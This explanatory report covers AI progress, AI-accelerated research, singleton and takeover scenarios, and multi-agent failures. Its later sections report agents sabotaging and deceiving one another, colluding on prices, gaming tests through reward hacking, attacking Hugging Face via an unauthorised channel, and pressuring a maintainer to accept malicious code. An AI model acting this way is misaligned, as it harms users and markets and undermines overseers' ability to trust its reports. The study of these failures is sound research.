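When a test gives credit only if every part of an answer is right, a model can improve steadily at each part while its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Partial credit would show the progress much earlier.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the apparent jumps, but not all of them. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed near chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave credit for partial progress. All-or-nothing scoring is also often appropriate, since a proof with a gap doesn't establish its theorem and a payment to the wrong account doesn't reach the person it was meant for.

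Averages can hide jumps too. Imagine an index of 100 tasks, each of which goes from complete failure to complete success overnight, with one task changing every few days. Over a year the index would climb in nearly a straight line, although no task improved gradually. Translators and tax advisers would each face a sudden change, on different days, that someone watching only the index would miss.

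A small improvement can also have a large effect if it reaches a threshold somebody has been waiting for. Suppose the imaginary insurer will remove human adjusters from small claims once its fraud agent's error rate drops below 1 per cent. Three new versions reduce the rate from 1.5 per cent to 1.3, then 1.1, then 0.9. The third improvement is no bigger than the second, but after it the insurer removes people from thousands of decisions, just as one more gain in range let aeroplanes cross the Atlantic.

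### Slow adoption as a brake

Even when AI methods improve suddenly, their effects on society may be gradual. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and their adoption by people and organisations. They think adoption will take decades. Factories gained little from electricity at first, for example, because owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came some forty years later, after firms had rearranged their buildings and work around many small motors. Hospitals and banks may also adopt AI slowly because they have laws to obey and good reasons to be careful.

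*AI as Normal Technology* uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, and a September 2025 guide to its argument repeats this. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. In November 2025, writers from both projects published a joint article in *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and people used it soon. Their disagreement is therefore narrower than the titles suggest, and is mostly about how soon this could happen.

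There is evidence for the brake even in software, where AI is most useful. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Code that passes a test may still not be useful to a company, and people have to do much of the work of making it useful.

But programmers have also adopted AI quickly. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds developers up by comparing tasks done with and without it. The results were unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part in a study that would make them work without AI. METR thought developers were probably getting a bigger speed-up than in early 2025, when its previous experiment found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

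Obstacles to adoption are weakest inside the AI companies. A laboratory that wants its researchers to use a new model doesn't have to wait for a regulator, retrain a profession or rebuild a factory. Slow adoption elsewhere may give insurers and clinics more time to prepare for new models, but it does little to slow the development of those models.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Progress would be fast even without help from AI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5 times, spending on computing power grows 2.5 times, and the efficiency of AI methods grows about 3 times. The combined growth is just over 11 times a year, which they round down to 10. Most of the efficiency gains came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, which helps explain why the overall trends are so smooth.

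AI could change this by doing the research itself, in the kind of loop Drexler described, and each doubling of capability might then take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, the endless series fits into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. This is hyperbolic growth, and no real process can follow it to the end. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to flatten the curve at some point, but nobody knows where. British warships were on such a curve in the 1860s, but it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

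The most detailed evidence comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

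These estimates are fragile. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it properly.

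A jump is also hard to distinguish from an acceleration here. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. Including unreleased models makes an acceleration more likely, but only a handful of people have seen the full data on those models.

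In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, adds that naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If the pace doubled only once, each year would bring two years' progress at the earlier pace, with no further speed-up.

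Another estimate starts with code. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, but researchers also read, plan and wait for experiments. In a model by Thomas Kwa that METR (2026) published, a researcher's overall gain U is

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)),

where g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding, β is the weight of coding in the job, and σ is how easily extra code can replace other work. The increase in code, 8, equals g^σ / U^(σ−1), because people spend their time differently once coding gets cheaper. Suppose β is one third. If σ is 2, then g is 4 and U is 2. If σ is very close to 1, g is 8 and U is the cube root of 8, which is again 2. The answer hardly depends on σ, the number that is hardest to know. Kwa concludes that a gain of more than two is plausible.

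It does assume that the additional code is as valuable as the old code. In a separate METR survey (2026), people typically reported that AI had made them three times as fast but had increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gave reasons to suspect that even those answers were too high.

Speeding up researchers also doesn't speed up a laboratory by the same amount. Suppose an experiment takes five days of human work and five days of computer time. Doubling the speed of the human work shortens the experiment from 10 days to 7.5, which makes the pace a third faster. Even infinitely fast researchers could only double it. In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. METR's findings that autumn count against this view, at least for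 Anthropic, unless AI was also helping researchers choose better experiments and waste fewer of them.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

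Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, however, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. This is compatible with the October report if improvements are getting harder to find, because a laboratory may then need more and more help from AI to keep up the same pace. He may also have been using the term loosely, or describing a change since the report.

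METR's assessment covers a single company, and Google DeepMind was reporting on itself. We would probably learn more from giving an outside team similar access to Google and OpenAI than from another public benchmark, particularly if the team could publish its findings.

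## Could one system or one developer still come to dominate?

If AI speeds up research at one laboratory more than at the others, it will get further ahead of them. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. If its rivals had stayed at the old pace, Anthropic would gain nine-tenths of a year of progress on them every year. People who expect a single power to dominate usually start from a lead like this and argue that little would stop it from growing.

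### One decision-maker at the top

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world with one unchallenged decision-maker at the top that also controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The decision-maker could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom even includes a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, if it is detailed enough to coordinate the whole world.

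A singleton may contain many agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, so a world full of separate AI services, firms and people could be one. A rival at the top level would rule out a singleton, so whether any owner can refuse an order matters more than how many owners there are.

Bostrom sees advantages in a singleton, which could, for example, end arms races. But if it went bad, there would be no other state to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. In 2005 he thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually.

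One way to form a singleton is to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom (2014) defines this as a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for "complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Whoever has the advantage may choose not to use it. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the most obvious arrangement would give the governing board of the first AGI project final authority over how the project's systems behave. Under that arrangement, a handful of people might decide whether to use the advantage.

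### How a small lead could grow

If two economies both grow by 3 per cent a year, one that starts 10 per cent larger stays 10 per cent larger. Forethought, a research group, considers what happens if growth itself speeds up as an economy gets larger, because AI lets people turn output into more labour. Its formula is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is the strength of the feedback. Suppose k is 0.1 a year, the leader starts at 1 and the follower starts at 0.9.

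| Years | Leader | Follower | Leader's output relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 times |
| 9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 times |
| 9.9 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 times |

In practice, growth would hit some limit, but by then the leader could be far ahead in output. The follower would still reach each level about 13 months after the leader, as it did at the start. Whether the lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do in 13 months.

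Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a project's lead might be long enough for it to dominate even if AI progress were gradual. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He put the chance that a single project or AI would gain such an advantage at 30 per cent or more.

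Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The lead in time shrinks if the projects share most of their discoveries. For example, a leader with 100 secret ideas is a year ahead of rivals who discover 100 a year. If everyone speeds up tenfold and the leader still has only 100 secrets, its lead falls to about five weeks. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough to dominate.

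Whether a leader could dominate therefore depends heavily on how well it can keep secrets. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that spying and leaking happen at human speed, so they could not keep up with a leader progressing 100 times faster than normal. That is reasonable for spies, but companies also reveal ideas when they sell products. Forethought notes that OpenAI's o1 announcement, with one graph, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of any model they can pay to use. If American AI directed workers in German factories, the machines they built would be in Germany, where others could copy them.

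Trade is another obstacle, because the United States produces about a quarter of world output and the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought estimates that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, which the United States and its allies together already have. It tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading.

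A single company would find it harder to dominate. In Forethought's example, the company starts with a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If rivals need nine months to catch up, the company's capital has to double every month to overtake the rest of the world in that time, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought originally expected a doubling to take about a year and thought the company would probably fail, but later came to find faster doubling more plausible. A government would also have very strong reasons to step in before the ninth month.

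### Dominance without a sudden jump

Slow progress may not prevent dominance either. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. These gaps tend to close because the follower can copy the leader. But wider use can also produce experience that improves the AI, and better AI gets more use. When hardware is not a constraint, the lead grows if

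β × ρ > a × b.

Here a and b are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close by themselves, β is how strongly use improves quality, and ρ is how strongly quality increases use. Suppose a and b are both 0.2 a year, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead eventually grows by about 10 per cent a year. The lead can grow this way without any sudden jump and without the AI improving itself.

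The model can't be used to estimate how likely this is, because nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI. Sytsma tried values from 0 to 1, and also assumed that AI could replace human labour perfectly and would work reliably. The more useful result is that the follower gains far more from acting while the gap is small.

There is a little evidence about β. In an undated comparison, the forecasting company FutureSearch describes Google's advantage in data as "structural and likely permanent", but rates Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as effectively tied. If having more data from users strongly improved a company's models, Google should have pulled ahead by now. However, years of search queries and videos may be less useful for training than records of agents completing tasks, which are much newer.

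### Do tools turn into agents?

Drexler expected bounded services to leave little demand for general agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that competition will turn these services into agents anyway. A "tool AI" here is a system that gives people information and leaves them to act on it, as a map program does when it lists routes.

Part of Branwen's argument is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the human partners at first helped a great deal, but by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

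Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and what to look up. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This second argument assumes that the agent has been trained enough to know when not to act, and it leaves out the damage an agent can do before anyone checks its work.

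Two early readers of Drexler's report had similar doubts. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Scott Alexander imagined a system that studies past ways of getting paperclips and gives people plans that are 10 per cent more effective. He thought there would be pressure to build an agent if it could do much better. He also wondered whether training systems to act in simulated worlds might be the easiest way to make good general reasoners. In a summary of the report, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that services would come first, but expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. He reasoned that in vision and language, systems trained on a whole job from start to finish had already beaten systems assembled from hand-designed stages.

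Much of this has held up. General models have replaced many narrow ones, and companies sell agents that write software and do other long tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes the move towards agents to business sense and user demand, which is close to Branwen's economic argument. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, often reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

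Drexler was still partly right. Today's models got much of their ability from predicting text, which involves no action in the world. Most agents also work on assigned jobs within a budget and a set of permissions, which is fairly close to his idea of a bounded service. And a market with millions of agents working for different employers would still be distributed. Branwen's argument is a good reason to expect fewer people inside the system, but it doesn't show that there will be only one owner.

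Drexler also argued that powerful services would be ready to contain a dangerous agent when somebody built one. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why there would be time to prepare, since anyone with access to the services could assemble an agent from them, or use them to design one, as soon as they were good enough. Developers turned general models into agents quickly, which favours Dai's view.

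### When do many parts make one agent?

A firm can sign a contract or break a promise even though it consists of many people. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call such a collective a group agent, meaning it holds views, pursues goals and acts on them as a unit. They use a puzzle called the discursive dilemma to explain why this takes more than adding up the members' opinions.

Suppose the woman with the burst pipe sues her insurer, and three judges hear the case. The insurer must pay if her policy covered burst pipes and the pipe burst while the policy was in force.

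| | Did the policy cover burst pipes? | Was it in force at the time? | Must the insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's views are consistent. The court can vote on the verdict and refuse the claim, although its majority views on the two questions imply that the insurer must pay. Or it can vote on the two questions and order payment, which two of its three judges think is wrong. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that treats all voters and all questions alike can guarantee a consistent result for every combination of views.

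A court that has to respect its past rulings needs some procedure that can override the majority on a particular question, so its view on that question may differ from that of most of its members. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right, without any mysterious group mind.

The insurer by itself is probably a group agent, but the system that handled the woman's claim is not, because the insurer, the fraud vendor and the bank each have their own aims, and nobody has to reconcile them.

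Thousands of copies of one model under one operator come much closer to being a single agent than the judges do. The copies will disagree less often because they share their training, and an orchestrator can settle the disagreements that remain. Genewein and colleagues point out that human organisations need layers of managers because people exchange information slowly. AI copies could exchange it so fast that one central planner might steer a huge group directly, and an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. The copies could also share what they learn by averaging the changes training makes to each. Genewein and colleagues are willing to count millions of instances as a single superintelligence.

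Shared training alone does not make AI systems a single agent. The copies in *Worse Together* served different users and often failed to coordinate even when they could talk to one another. If the woman and her insurer both used agents built on the same model, the agents would have similar habits but work for opposing sides.

Whether copies of a model act as a single entity depends more on who operates them than on how they were trained. A company that runs all the copies for its own purposes can give them one goal and stop any that depart from it. If it rents them to thousands of customers, their everyday work is distributed across thousands of goals, but the company keeps central control because it can change how they all behave with one update. The copies may also all make the same mistake at once.

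### How concentrated is AI in 2026?

Only a few companies train frontier models. FutureSearch thinks that xAI has a chance of joining the three leaders but is far behind them, and calls Meta a dark horse. Costa estimates that the three leaders receive nearly 90% of what enterprises spend on language models.

A close race between developers gives some protection against a singleton. When Claude Fable 5.2 set its record in November, it was about four months of normal progress ahead of the previous best model. That lead falls just inside the range that Kokotajlo once thought decisive, but only if progress is about 90 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but they limit what the leaders can charge. Nobody can recall copies already on other people's computers, though developers could stop releasing new open-weight models.

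The need for computing power keeps most newcomers out. According to Genewein and colleagues, the amount used in the largest training runs has roughly quadrupled every year for a decade. At that rate, a company that matched the leaders and then stopped expanding would have about a thousandth of their computing power after five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Money can't close that gap quickly. Sytsma's figures imply that the world was spending about $410 billion a year on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, and that a data centre takes between 15 months and five and a half years to build. A chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years.

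The laboratories in turn depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from large cloud companies, including Google, which competes with both. These dependencies make the industry fragile, but they also make it harder for any one developer to dominate. Forethought doubts that even a country could produce advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity.

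A laboratory could also drop out because it ran out of money. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had reached its year-end revenue target, $30 billion at an annual rate, eight months early. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts if its revenue did not grow faster. Many people in the industry are betting that several laboratories will succeed. An investor in both companies told Axios that the bigger worry would be one laboratory becoming dominant, though that investor has a financial reason to hope neither does. Still, two failures or mergers would be enough to reduce the three leaders to one.

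### Several routes at once

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, treats the single system and the group as compatible. In the paper, artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do the work perhaps ten times faster. The paper describes four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power and data, new kinds of AI methods, large groups of agents, and AI that improves AI.

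Progress on one route can help with the others. A company might train a larger model, run a million copies of it as an organised group, and have the group work on designing the next model. This would be both a collective and a single developer's system.

Genewein and colleagues think that a group of AGI agents could have a central planner or work like a market, with prices and auctions, and that different situations may favour different arrangements. They observe that today's groups benefit mostly from working in parallel and that the agents' specialisation is often superficial. This favours central planning for now, because a market is less useful when the agents have much the same skills.

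Falling costs may make it harder for one system or developer to dominate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They expect today's AI abilities to become a commodity that customers can buy from interchangeable suppliers, even if the newest models remain expensive.

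An old model may be good enough for a fixed task, but not for competing against someone with a better one. In computer security, cheaper AI helps both attackers and defenders, so both have a reason to pay for the best model available. The insurer might eventually be able to buy its claim summaries from dozens of suppliers but still need one of three companies to protect its payment system.

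## What can go wrong between agents that are each well behaved?

Developers mostly test AI agents one at a time. In use, the agents share markets, queues and software projects with other companies' agents, or with copies of themselves, and tests of a single agent reveal little about how they will interact. A self-driving car built for Britain and one built for France would each be safe at home, and an inspector who examined either alone would find nothing wrong with it, but if they met on the same road they would drive straight at each other.

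*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome even though another possible outcome would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete or work independently.

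### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues produced miscoordination much like that of the two cars. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in only 2. The trained pair failed because each copy had correctly learned a different rule.

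For conflict, they cite a test in which 15 language models managed shared resources, such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. Slight overfishing can be enough to empty a lake. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's fishing double in number before the next. Five boats can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock drops from 100 tonnes to 80 and then to 40, and the third month's fishing empties the lake.

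Their case of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using automatic pricing software in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations, and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. The evidence is indirect because it consists of prices, not any agreement between the programs. But pricing software can learn that undercutting a rival doesn't pay, even if nobody intended it to.

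More capable agents should miscoordinate less, since they can usually tell each other what they plan to do. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its owner's interests against everyone else's. The skills that help two agents avoid a collision, such as communicating quickly and predicting each other's behaviour, would also help them fix prices.

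### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems caused trouble together long before language models existed. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, then recovered most of it almost as quickly.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the value of shares it already held. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account of what followed:

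| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling. |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The E-mini has fallen 5.1 per cent. Buyers' outstanding orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number that morning. The exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to recover. |
| 3:08 p.m. | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price. |

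High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought many of the fund's contracts, then began trading them among themselves. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

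This made the market look busy when it had hardly any real buyers left. The fund's program set its selling speed by trading volume, so under its 9 per cent rule, 27,000 contracts traded among fast traders would lead it to sell about 2,430 more. Those sales would push the price down further and leave the fast traders with more contracts to sell.

The trouble also spread from the E-mini to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

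In his statement *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a commissioner of the US futures regulator, said there was "no one culprit" for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues similarly found that the fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moved. The trading programs were all doing more or less what their owners had built them to do.

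The trading programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. A modern AI agent might detect that a price made no sense and stop trading, but if many agents run on the same model, they might all detect this at the same moment and sell.

### Three agents with incompatible jobs

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments tested how current agents behave in groups. In one, three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. None knew about the others at the start. Each job was reasonable on its own, but at most one could succeed. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each of several models, for four hours each time.

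All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and disguise their own. One Opus 4.8 agent later admitted, "I behaved badly". In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent shut the others out or the run never ended. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

That figure makes the truces look more peaceful than they were. Mythos agents often locked the others out first and restored their access later. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest for the fastest version of the software, and the agent working in the language Rust privately considered which measures would look neutral but favour Rust. The losers then accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. If three different companies owned the agents, two of the companies might be unhappy that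 their agents had agreed to give up the job. It would have been better to ask a person to resolve the contradiction, as some agents did.

An agent that sabotages its colleagues is not well behaved, but a developer who tested one of these agents alone on the same job would have had no reason to expect sabotage.

### When each agent knows only part of the story

Groups can also make bad decisions without hostility. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same two points in Anna's favour, and each knows one point in Ben's favour that the others don't. Together they have four points for Ben and two for Anna, but each agent on its own sees Anna ahead by two to one.

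Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions of this kind about hiring, investments and property, 400 times for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of every other model did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence when they had it. *Worse Together* describes a similar problem, in which information did not reach the right agent in time.

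Making agents trust each other more is not a safe fix. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes and make similar decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't warned about this, but it could have caught the liar by comparing reports. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models dropped to about 62 per cent. An agent that trusts a lone dissenter will do better in the hiring problem but worse with a lying scout. People manage this trade-off partly through reputations, courts and peer review, and agents don't yet have much like these.

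### When all the agents think alike

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their separate version of the code the same name. The matching names were harmless, but making the same choice would be a serious problem if the agents were competing for something scarce. In an experiment with a shared job queue of limited capacity, agents that had no other way to coordinate kept resubmitting their requests many times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

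Similar agents can also cooperate too well. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which each could buy for 10, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

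The sellers' owners would probably be pleased, but their customers would pay more. A real company would presumably tell its agent to obey competition law, which should discourage open agreements. It is less obvious what a law-abiding agent should do when it can see its rivals' prices and knows that cutting its own will only make them cut theirs.

### How cheating spreads

One agent's bad behaviour can also change how the others behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, writing down the design and predictions of each one in advance. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to write code that treated the test's inputs as a special case, and to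 stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

Some agents also had a file of their teammates' earlier work, each entry labeled with the result of the automatic check. The figures below come from several of the experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the file | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the file, marked as accepted | 94% |
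| A teammate's cheat in the file, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| Network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

In the networks, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, without any labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. After one round, 11 per cent of the remaining agents were cheating, and three rounds later 30 per cent were.

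Agents often started cheating without a bad example to follow. In teams that started with an empty file, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The agents apparently took a description of the checking system as permission to cheat, even though their instructions still included the rule against cheating.

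A teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to cheat, which may be part of why so many agents copied one. But when Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, they copied it much more often if the label marked it as accepted, so permission seems to matter as well as knowing how.

The habit of cheating was fairly short-lived. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

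These figures need some care because every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About four-fifths of the agents also ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models differed a lot. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent with GPT-4.1, but only from 17 to 58 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

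Claude models also resisted in a small informal test. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to fix a small program 200 times. The tests contradicted one another, so an agent that left them unchanged could pass only by cheating. In 80 of the runs, the program already contained a cheat, with a note that someone had approved it. No agent copied the cheat, but none removed it either, so the next agent would still find it.

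Mawer concludes that agents learn to cheat from what a system accepts, and that existing code matters less. That may be right, but Mawer tested only Claude models, and the one Claude model Vaid tested didn't copy anything either, so the choice of model could entirely explain why the two results differ. We also can't assume that Claude models always resist copying, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

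### Incidents outside the laboratory

Three recent incidents involved groups of agents acting on real targets. In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published a review of them by its research strategist, William Anderson.

The largest incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep separate. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get the answers to their test. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes one agent that argued in its reasoning that it should carry on because its peers were doing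 the same. This sounds a lot like what happened in Vaid's experiments.

But these agents were hardly well behaved to begin with. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and was using models with weaker safeguards against hacking. Many of the agents had been trying to cheat after OpenAI mistakenly gave them impossible tasks, and Anderson thinks agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The incident is therefore weak evidence that a group can corrupt good agents. It is better evidence that a group can do more than its members could alone, since the agents used one another's discoveries in an attack that might otherwise have failed.

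Britain's AI Security Institute reported the second incident in August. It said Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressured the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code during a security test. Copies of the model in separate runs had also found ways to coordinate.

The third fits this section's question best. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude agents for espionage by dividing the campaign into tasks that looked harmless. An agent that did one of these tasks could be well behaved, since its instructions didn't reveal the campaign's purpose. Safeguards that checked each task separately missed the campaign for the same reason. People planned the campaign, so a safer model would not necessarily have prevented it.

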